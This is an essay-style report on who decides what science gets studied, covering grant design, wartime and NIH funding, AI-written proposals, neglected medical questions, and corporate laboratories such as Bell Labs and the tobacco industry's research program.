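Some scientists change direction without anyone telling them what to study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research funder, gives selected biomedical scientists stable support that isn't tied to a particular study. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes this model as "people not projects". In a 2011 paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the institute's investigators with leading scientists on NIH grants. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), they found that the Howard Hughes investigators wrote more high-impact and more low-impact papers, and were more likely to change the direction of their research.

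If successful scientists change topics more when they have freedom, part of what NIH would have to pay them to switch is probably compensation for accepting someone else's topic. The comparison can't establish this, though, because Howard Hughes grants are larger and longer than NIH grants and usually have fewer conditions, and any of these features could explain the difference. The institute also picks its investigators, and may pick people who are already more inclined to change topics.

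Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effects of money and time by surveying professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research project, and randomly varied the grant's size and length. Professors then chose how it would change their work. They could take on riskier projects, work faster, explore less familiar topics, expand existing projects, or make their results more accurate and reliable.

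Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without permanent jobs. With longer grants, all groups felt less need to work quickly. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore new directions. Neither the size nor the length of a grant affected how much professors cared about accuracy.

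All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute recently extended its grants from five years to seven and said this would let researchers take more risks. If the survey is right, the extension alone will change few people's plans.

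The professors also valued money much more than time. Myers and Tham modeled the value of a grant of amount *A* and length *D* as proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), and estimated γ at about 0.8. At the margin, another year is worth (1 − γ)/γ × *A*/*D*, or a quarter of the grant's annual amount. A professor with a $1 million grant over five years would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, which matches the average Myers and Tham report.

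The survey respondents were considering imaginary grants, and might behave differently with real money. Still, Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mainly because it changes who applies, and has less influence on what recipients do. That could explain why the effects in the survey were small while the differences at Howard Hughes were large. A funder who wants different research should therefore look for different scientists, though with AI agents it could change the instructions instead.

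### Central direction in wartime

Polanyi's example of failed planning was a set of committees with no money to offer. American medical research in the Second World War is a better test, because its planners had both money and an urgent purpose. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, which draws on a 2025 history he wrote with Gross, the Committee on Medical Research ran the first serious US federal program of medical research funding. It set priorities with the military, paid for everything from fundamental studies to clinical trials and manufacturing, and made sure that the groups involved shared what they learned.

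The program's results included mass production of penicillin, blood substitutes, malaria treatments, and steroids, and they shaped drug development for decades. Some of these problems still required scientific research, not just engineering, so the program shows that a funder can direct research toward chosen goals.

But the committee put aside work that did not serve those goals. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new NIH grants program after the war, wrote in 1946 that "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed" and that such bypaths often lead to more important findings than the main road. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the wartime research office, stressed that many of the office's major advances depended on prewar basic research. A country could direct its scientists this way for a few years by drawing on earlier discoveries, but it would eventually need new ones.

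Nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved with the same money and a free choice of topics. The war may also have made scientists easier to direct, because many presumably wanted to help win it. Even so, many resented political control, and Bush's 1945 plan for peacetime science was partly meant to reassure them. It called for the federal government to fund basic research at universities with little political interference. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted more planning and accountability to elected officials.

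While they argued, NIH took over the committee's 46 remaining contracts and began making grants largely on Bush's terms. Van Slyke promised researchers freedom from federal direction. Ginexi's *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* reports that the program awarded 264 grants to scientists at 77 universities in its first year. Campaigners such as Mary Lasker, who wanted progress against disease, then helped NIH's budget grow from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. The agency added institutes for particular diseases, so politics influenced how much money each area received, while scientists mostly chose the questions within it.

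In practice, peer review gave much of the control to other scientists. An internal NIH review in 1976 was positive about peer review overall but recorded a common complaint that it favored conventional research over unorthodox ideas. NIH made innovation an explicit criterion in 1997, yet in 2003 the National Research Council still found that high-risk proposals did badly. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used targeted calls for proposals partly to support risky work that might fail in ordinary review. Funders can therefore use such calls to add questions that peer reviewers would have turned down.

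### Political control since 2025

The balance between scientists and politicians is again in dispute. Elizabeth Ginexi managed more than $132 million in NIH grants before leaving the agency in April 2025. In *Written Testimony* to Congress in June 2026, Ginexi (2026) called the changes at NIH under the Trump administration "a transfer of authority from scientists to political appointees". This is the judgment of an experienced insider who opposes the changes, and it does not measure how far research topics have moved.

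Such a transfer would probably let political officials remove topics more effectively than create expertise in new ones, at least while people do the research. The work on switching costs suggests that attracting scientists to a new topic is expensive, but a funder can end work on an old one by refusing to pay for it. Officials can also change the mix of topics without persuading anyone to switch, by picking different winners from a large pool of applicants. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, an interview with another former NIH official, reports that the agency once funded 60% of applications and now funds 10%. If agents can take up a new topic within days, officials could create expertise in new topics as well as remove old ones.

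### AI-written proposals

AI is already changing the proposals funders choose from. *Research with AI Agents* describes national and international programs as flooded with proposals, because applicants can write them faster than ever, and reviewers as barely able to cope without using AI themselves. If AI assesses proposals that AI wrote, people may lose influence over research goals both in writing proposals and in assessing them. NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work.

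The best evidence on how these proposals differ comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses about 5,700 confidential proposals, including failed ones, that researchers at two large universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with public summaries of about 131,000 awards from the two agencies. All date from 2021 to 2025.

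To detect AI writing, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from before ChatGPT and recorded which words became more common. This let them estimate what share of the sentences in a newer summary AI had modified. The summaries fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had modified around 10 to 15% of sentences. They also ranked projects by their average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before, so a project at the 90th percentile was more unusual than 90% of its peers.

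They then compared each investigator's proposals and awards with others by the same person. Those with more AI involvement were closer to what the agency had recently funded. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points for NSF awards and about four for NIH awards. The shift is modest for one project, but it appeared at both agencies, among submitted proposals as well as funded ones.

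To test whether AI had only made the prose more uniform, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021 without changing the science. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the similarity seems to lie in the projects themselves. But AI may not have caused it. Investigators may use AI more often for safe proposals that they already expect a funder to like, and comparing proposals from the same investigator does not rule that out.

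At NIH, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more publications afterward, but not significantly more of the most highly cited papers. At NSF, AI involvement had no detectable association with funding or publications. The difference may come from how the agencies review proposals, but Qian and colleagues consider that explanation speculative.

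Investigators who used more AI did not move further from their own earlier proposals, but their new projects looked more like those the agency had funded the year before. If an agency funds more of these proposals, applicants will have an even more uniform set of examples to imitate, though no official will have decided to narrow the agenda.

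## What medicine shows about questions no one pays for

A narrower agenda does the most harm if it leaves out valuable questions, but these are hard to count because nobody is working on them. They are easiest to count in medicine, where registries list clinical trials and health statistics show what people fall ill with and die of. These records suggest at least four reasons why good questions go unstudied. The answer may come too late for a company to profit, the patients who need it may be unable to pay, a sponsor may not want to hear it, or scientists may be used to working on something else. Cheaper research labor would help with some of these problems much more than others.

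### Answers that come too late

Over about five years, US regulators approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form. One, Avastin, extended life from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether the time it takes to test a drug could explain such patterns.

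A company usually patents a drug when it discovers it, and the patent lasts 20 years. The company must then run trials, which for most cancers have to show that patients live longer. Such a trial is quick if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but it uses up much of the patent's term if most would live for another decade. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for the trial on advanced cancer, which took three years, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the one on early cancer, which took 18.

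In their model, if a patent lasts *T* years and testing takes *L*, the company has a monopoly for a share 1 − δ^(*T* − *L*) of the drug's useful life. Here δ is the weight society gives to each year of the drug's use relative to the year before, allowing for the risk that something better replaces it, and the useful life is weighted in the same way. With a 20-year patent and an illustrative δ of 0.95, that share is 58% for a three-year trial and 10% for an 18-year trial. If companies are also more impatient than society and discount each year by a further 5%, the figures fall to 36% and 4%. Society prefers quick answers too, but the value it places on the research falls more slowly as trials get longer.

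To test this, Budish and colleagues matched survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localized cancer, whose five-year survival rate is about 70%. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

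Blood cancers suggest that early cancers get fewer trials because those trials take longer, not simply because early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. For leukemias and lymphomas, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, such as blood cell counts, as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, patient groups with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Where survival was short, and a surrogate therefore saved little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which suggests they aren't easier to study in general.

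Public funders also ran fewer trials where patients survived longer, but the drop was smaller. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. The registry doesn't list a sponsor for about half the trials, but of the roughly 120 known to have lasted more than 20 years, essentially all had public funding. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and every approval relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

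Budish and colleagues also estimated how much life is lost to the waiting. If survival in other cancers had improved between 1973 and 2003 as it did in blood cancers, the five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that totals around 890,000 life-years. They call this estimate "rough at best." At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Companies' incentives explain only part of the loss, because even a funder who cared only about patients would do more research if answers came sooner.

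*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the pattern, on the grounds that companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, most of which have high survival rates. But these cancers are common, and a breast cancer trial may admit only patients whose disease has spread. Budish and colleagues found a similar relationship when they compared stages of the same cancer.

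Automation could speed up the work around a trial, but researchers would still have to wait decades to learn whether a vaccine given to men at 20 prevents prostate cancer in their fifties. Automation might help more by finding new surrogate endpoints. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Regulators later accepted both as surrogates, and almost all the main heart drugs reached the market through trials that measured one or the other. No single company had much reason to pay for Framingham, because its rivals would have benefited too.

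AI agents could search existing health records for other surrogates at little cost. Someone would still have to collect the records and then confirm that changing a surrogate helps patients. For example, doctors can track prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not help patients live longer.

### Patients who cannot pay

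Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s, doctors still relied on an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A less dangerous treatment had already been developed, but according to Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, the company that made it had stopped production in 1995 because it wasn't profitable.

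Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts worldwide funding for research on neglected diseases, which include malaria and tuberculosis, at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. Funding fell by almost $97 million more in 2024, the third yearly decline in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, against a target of $5 billion a year that countries had agreed at the United Nations, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). By contrast, *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* cites a count of 4,006 randomized trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. Even cancer research favors richer markets, since sponsors have shown little interest in running trials in African countries.

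These figures don't compare research on each disease with the harm it causes, so they can't show the exact size of the imbalance. PATH cites an estimate that every dollar spent on health research yields $405 in value to society. Organizations that want more funding promote this figure, and it may be far too high. Even a tenth of it would be an excellent return, but most of that value would go to patients who can't pay for it.

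Patients in poor countries also have little say in which questions get studied. Ravelo (2025) reports that about 90% of what rich countries spend on global health research goes to their own institutions. South Africa is a partial exception. It put about $133 million into health research between 2015 and 2024, mainly for work on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and COVID-19. PATH argues that countries that finance their own research keep control over its priorities.

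Cheaper research labor would make new treatments less expensive to find, but it would not give these patients money to buy them. It may also help with discovery rather than with clinical trials, where money is short. PATH reports that many candidate treatments for neglected diseases are reaching these costly trials just as donors cut back. If AI finds more candidates, more of them will wait for a trial. A nonprofit developer with a fixed budget would still gain, because it could spend its savings from discovery on testing.

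### Answers a sponsor would rather not have

A company may avoid a question it has the money and time to study, because the answer could hurt sales. In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of existing studies) on industry's influence on research agendas. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a paper on alcohol industry funding, cites the review as evidence that industry-funded research can move whole fields toward topics that support commercial interests over public health.

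Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by the food industry, and *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarizes what they found. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, while about 10% concerned highly processed food. Exercise does matter for health, and a study of it may be sound. The bias is in how many studies there are of each subject, so checking the quality of any one paper would not reveal it. But the percentages alone can't show what the same scientists would have studied with other funding.

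Drug companies have a similar reason to avoid comparing their drugs with rivals' drugs. A doctor choosing between two rival drugs wants to know which works better, but in a 2006 overview of clinical trials, most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

Companies can also sponsor a professor instead of a project. A month after Canada legalized cannabis in October 2018, two universities announced research chairs paid for by cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists some of their topics: the drug's medical potential, its possible role in addressing opioid overdoses, and the genetics of growing the plant in cold climates.

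It is hard to prove that funding changed what a field studied, except in the case of tobacco, where lawsuits forced companies to release their internal documents. Some alcohol researchers say the industry pays for only certain kinds of question, but *Alcohol industry involvement in science* warns that these are opinions, not findings. Studies of universities' links with business disagree about whether those links have skewed academic research, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticizes the methods on both sides. Scientists who answer surveys may not notice outside influence, and studies of direct sponsorship miss scientists who take no company money but work on topics companies have made prominent.

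Cheap research labor should weaken sponsors' control here, because other people often want the answers that a company avoids. An independent group could have agents analyze public data on processed food for very little money. But it could not analyze trial data that a company keeps private. The company could also use the same agents to produce many more studies of exercise.

### Genes that scientists ignore

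Scientists neglect valuable questions even when they face no commercial pressure. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 36 sources on human genes that carry the instructions for proteins, and found that 27% of these genes had never been the subject of a full publication.

Stoeger and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features and nothing about the gene's history. For genes the model had not seen, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Just 15 features did nearly as well, including the length of the gene, the electrical charge of its protein, and how much of its product various tissues contain. Researchers had long suspected that these features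 made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

Those early advantages have lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits in large genetic surveys, but they received thirteen times as much attention.

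Public money followed the same pattern. Stoeger and colleagues could predict NIH spending on each gene with a correlation of 0.70, using the features of genes and the dates of early research on related genes. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using those links alone gave a correlation of 0.43. Even NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative work showed the same imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

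Even if a model can predict which genes get attention, habit may not be the cause, since some neglected genes are still hard to study. But for 83% of the genes without a full publication, researchers had already collected data that could help in planning an experiment. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but for a long time nobody followed it up.

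A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that neglected genes often turn up in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, but scientists leave them out when they summarize and write up their results. They have sensible personal reasons to choose familiar genes, which are safer. *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* notes that following up one candidate gene can take months or years, and that choosing the wrong one can badly damage the career of the person doing the work.

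Automated research could do the most to reduce this kind of neglect. Agents have no careers to protect, and the less it costs to follow up a gene, the less a scientist risks on an obscure one. A laboratory could tell its agents to examine every gene an experiment picks out, starting with those that have the fewest papers. But someone has to give that instruction, because agents that rely on the published literature will find far more about well-studied genes. Testing what a gene does also requires laboratory work, even with agents.

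Stoeger and colleagues estimated that it would take at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently at the rate of progress they observed. They proposed stable, long-term funding for scientists who work on the unknown, to offset the career pressure to conform. That remedy relies on the scientist's freedom, whereas neglected diseases mostly need someone to pay for a particular product.

### Paying for neglected questions

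Around 2000, about a dozen nonprofit product development partnerships began to make medicines that companies had no commercial reason to develop. They combine public and charitable money with companies' expertise. One of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, worked with the drug company Sanofi on a cure for sleeping sickness that patients take as a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered it in June 2026.

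The partnerships depend on a few donors, who can change their minds. Funding to the partnerships for neglected-disease research fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, then cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. Anderson reports that a senior German research official, speaking at a summit in Berlin, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that good work no longer guaranteed funding. Philanthropy has filled part of the gap, but it has also given one foundation great influence over which diseases get attention.

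In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, at a price that makes it worth developing, and pay only if it succeeds. The best-known example began in 2009 with $1.5 billion for vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. These vaccines have since reached more than 100 million children. But one was already on sale in rich countries, and others were close to completion, so the scheme did more to increase supply than to start research on a new question. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that much of the money went to two large companies whose vaccines were already profitable.

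*Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, an earlier critique of a proposed $3 billion commitment, predicted that such promises would do little for basic research. Part of its argument rests on a study that the proposal's supporters had cited, in which Finkelstein found that when the expected market for a vaccine grew by a dollar a year, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research. Large firms responded by testing vaccines they had already discovered, while the smaller firms, where most innovation took place, joined in only later, and only if the larger market lasted. GlaxoSmithKline had set aside a malaria vaccine candidate for 15 years, and apparently resumed work on it because someone paid for the testing in advance.

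If AI makes research labor cheaper, donors who promise to pay for a finished product could draw companies into earlier stages of research without promising more. Suppose a vaccine needs three stages of work, each of which costs 1 and has a 50% chance of success. A company that starts at the first stage breaks even only if the finished product is worth 14. If AI cuts the cost of every stage to 0.1, a promise of 1.4 is enough to break even. But if the last stage is a clinical trial that still costs 1, donors have to promise 3.2. A smaller promise could then draw companies into earlier research than before, though most of the remaining cost would be for the trial.

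## What industrial laboratories chose to study

Drug companies tend to avoid questions that won't pay within the life of a patent, but a few large American companies once paid scientists to do research with no product in mind. The best known was the telephone company AT&T, whose scientists at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, developed information theory and made the first discovery in radio astronomy. The history of such laboratories helps explain when companies let researchers choose their own questions and why they stop.

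### Bell Labs and its secure income

In the mid-1950s AT&T controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States and 85% of those for local calls. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its investment. AT&T therefore had little to gain by cutting research, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) point out in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* describes this arrangement as a "research tax" on every phone call.

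The company's size also gave it a reason to study many subjects. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branches of science would improve telephones, but a business this large could expect to use discoveries from many of them. Still, federal investigators reported in 1934 that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225 of the inventions. Open-ended research was a small part of the work. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, puts the Research Area at 10% of the organization.

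Managers influenced the research agenda mainly by hiring. Around 1960, Bell Labs had no geneticists and few organic chemists. Once hired into the Research Area, scientists largely chose their own problems, and managers tried not to order anyone off a subject. James Fisk, the laboratory's president, guessed that about a tenth of all scientific problems were interesting, and that only 1 or 2% of those would also be worth Bell's while. According to Good Science Project's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, managers developed a few constraints and rules of thumb so that scientists would find those problems themselves.

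William Shockley's transistor project at Bell shows how an industrial laboratory chose what to study. In 1945 Bell brought its solid-state physicists together in a group that cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Early project reports gave the purpose of the semiconductor work as understanding semiconductors and didn't mention amplifiers, although Shockley badly wanted to build one. The team discovered its amplifier unexpectedly while investigating why an earlier design had failed, so no manager could have scheduled the discovery. The scientists often sensed what was promising before they could explain it to others.

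If a scientist at Bell moved to a new subject and it turned out to be useful, the company hired more people to work on it. If not, managers eventually asked the scientist to return to work that interested the company or leave. They asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, to change his line of research. Bell had paid for the discovery that began radio astronomy, but the field developed mainly elsewhere.

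### The 1956 settlement

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a breakup. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. About 58% of the patents had their main use outside the telephone industry.

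Watzinger and colleagues compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. The decree increased other companies' citations to Bell's patents by 17% between 1955 and 1960. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T still controlled the main customers.

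The decree barely affected how much research Bell did. AT&T's secure income allowed it to keep spending about 0.5% of its operating revenue on research and development, and because revenue grew, the staff of Bell Labs rose from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. But a larger share of its patents now concerned telecommunications, since that was the only business it could enter. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence on citations because it comes from a single company.

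### After the breakup

A second antitrust case split the local telephone companies from AT&T in 1984. Bell Labs' research organization had 300 to 400 people in the physical sciences in the late 1970s, but only about 60 doing basic research in those fields by 2001, according to *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (Physics Today, 2001). *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (Laser Focus World, August 2008) cited a report in *Nature* that four scientists remained in fundamental physics at the main site. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at Bell Labs, told Feder in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) that for his first 30 years there the criterion was "Do good physics." After that, managers wanted scientists to help the company, and later to find work that outsiders would fund. Bell's vice president of research disagreed that fundamental work had ended, and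 said that about 20% of his 850 staff were doing undirected research.

The breakup was only one cause of the decline. Many of the cuts came in the early 1990s, when competition increased. Basic research partly recovered after AT&T spun off Bell Labs in 1996 as part of a new company, Lucent. In the late 1990s one scientist there was mapping dark matter and another was studying how slugs remember smells, though managers expected both to help with practical problems too. Then the telecommunications market crashed, and by 2001 Lucent had half as many researchers as in 1999.

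Outside Bell, the breakup seems to have increased the amount and variety of telecommunications research. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents in Bell's technologies, or about 1,065 more a year. These patents also covered about 9% more of the Patent Office's narrow categories of inventions. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important patents did not.

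Judged by patents, the breakup of the Bell System let more companies pursue more kinds of invention. But patents are a poor guide to research that nobody expects to sell, such as mapping dark matter, and the breakup also ended the monopoly that had paid for physics with no obvious connection to telephones.

### DuPont and Xerox

The chemical company DuPont started a program of fundamental research without the telephone monopoly revenue that AT&T had. In late 1926 its chemical director, Charles Stine, persuaded the executive committee to fund what he called "pure science", according to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*. Stine argued that it would bring prestige, make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates, and strengthen ties with universities, and he mentioned practical results last.

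One of his recruits was Wallace Carothers, a young Harvard instructor who was already studying polymers, the long-chain molecules in rubber and plastics. According to the Science History Institute's *Wallace Hume Carothers*, his immediate boss soon asked him to look into a material that might lead to synthetic rubber. In April 1930 his colleague Julian Hill found that one of the group's new polymers could form strong threads. According to the biographical entry *Carothers, Wallace Hume*, DuPont then delayed publication of Carothers's paper until it had planned its patents, and the group had to change its aims despite the academic freedom the company had promised. The work eventually led to nylon.

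As in Aghion and colleagues' model, the company had much more to gain by directing its chemists once they were close to a product.

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) invented the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that most computers now use. Xerox mainly sold copiers, and Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. If a company's business is narrower than AT&T's, its best discoveries are more likely to be useful to other companies instead.

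### The decline across large companies

The retreat from science went well beyond these famous laboratories. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) studied data from 1980 to 2006 on 4,608 publicly traded American companies that did research and development and had at least one patent. Over this period, the average number of scientific papers per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled.

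Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back over a decade, from about 19 papers a year to about 14. The number of papers in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

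Investors also came to value corporate science less. Among companies with established research programs, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 a decade later. The value associated with patents did not fall. In the earlier years, acquirers paid more for companies that had published papers, but in the later years they did not. However, only 836 of the 26,884 acquired companies had published any.

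Greater secrecy does not seem to explain why companies published fewer papers. That motive should have led them to cut applied papers first, since these reveal the most to rivals, but they mainly cut basic ones. A company that still wanted scientific ability would also have kept paying for it in acquisitions. Nor did science become less useful for invention, since corporate patents cited more of it than before and the cited work was no older.

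Companies would publish fewer papers if research became more expensive or if they benefited less from it. Higher costs should make the scientific ability they already have more valuable, because it would be expensive to replace, whereas a smaller benefit would make it less valuable. The number of papers and the value of that ability both fell, so Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that companies were gaining less from doing their own research.

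The decline in corporate science has several possible explanations. One is a division of labor in which universities do the science, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large companies buy the results. In a survey of American companies that had introduced new products between 2007 and 2009, 49% said the most important one had originated outside the company. Stronger competition may also make companies more worried about rivals using their discoveries, and companies that concentrate on one line of business have fewer uses for an unexpected result. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalization and this narrowing of companies' businesses. Impatient shareholders may also have contributed. Arora and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another.

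If companies moved research to universities, scientists may have gained control over questions that managers used to influence. If companies instead stopped doing research because rivals benefited too much from it, no one may be funding work on some of those questions. The acquisition prices suggest another problem. A start-up that can't sell its science has to keep going until it has a patent or a product, so it may avoid questions that take longer.

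Automation could bring some of this research back. If AI cut the cost of a corporate paper by 90%, the paper could be worth a third of what it was in the 1980s and still return more per dollar. This comparison is rough, because a correlation with stock prices doesn't measure what any one paper earns. Rivals could also use AI to exploit published results faster, which would give companies another reason not to publish.

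### Freedom as a recruitment benefit

Stine expected pure science to help DuPont hire chemists, and Bell also used it to recruit. Bell's salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory, yet it attracted scientists who would have refused to work at any other. It could afford many of them because of its monopoly profits, and according to Physics World, university jobs did not pay very well at the time. After the breakup, Lucent still said it supported basic research partly to recruit top scientists. This history is consistent with Scott Stern's finding that biologists accept lower salaries for more freedom.

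Companies let scientists publish and follow their own interests partly to recruit them. They don't have to recruit AI systems this way, so as AI takes over research labor, they lose one reason to grant this freedom. They may still offer it to the people they need to direct the work.

Companies may lose a second reason to do open science. Publishing and attending conferences have helped company scientists keep up with outside research and recognize what was worth buying. AI agents can read the published literature whether or not their owner contributes to it. They can't read unpublished work, though, and university scientists may be less willing to share it with a company that offers nothing in return.

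Bell also gave its scientists freedom because managers often knew less than they did about which experiments were worth trying. That reason can still apply to AI agents. A company may therefore let agents choose their next experiment, as Bell did with its scientists, while controlling which field they work in and what happens to the results.

### Tobacco companies and the questions they avoided

The tobacco industry used research funding to protect its product. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to tumors in mice, the major American cigarette companies published a statement promising to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health." They set up a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists for decades.

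Much of this research was competent. The council paid for many studies of how cancer develops in cells, how heredity affects disease, and what else might cause the illnesses common among smokers. These questions were legitimate, but studying them also helped the industry by suggesting that the role of cigarettes was still uncertain. Scientific advisers reviewed the ordinary grants. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero et al., 1995) found that industry lawyers had helped select a separate group of "special projects", some of which were meant for use in court or before Congress.

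Companies also stopped their own research when it threatened their business. At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted and closed their laboratory in 1984.

Outsiders learned how these choices were made mainly from internal documents. In 1994 an anonymous sender gave thousands of pages from the company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to release millions more, and the 1998 settlements closed the council. Without the documents, readers of the published studies could have seen which subjects were missing but not why.

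Employees were an obstacle to this kind of control because they could disclose what they knew. DeNoble testified to Congress in 1994, and other employees talked to journalists and regulators. A company that used AI agents for its most sensitive research would have fewer potential witnesses. The agents' instructions and logs could be better evidence than anyone's memory, but only if the company kept them and a court could obtain them.

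### AI research moves into companies

Research on AI has moved toward industry while other corporate science has declined. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

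Computing power has also shifted toward companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues examined about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from about 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most-cited AI papers, so industry's dominance is weaker in ideas than in building leading systems.

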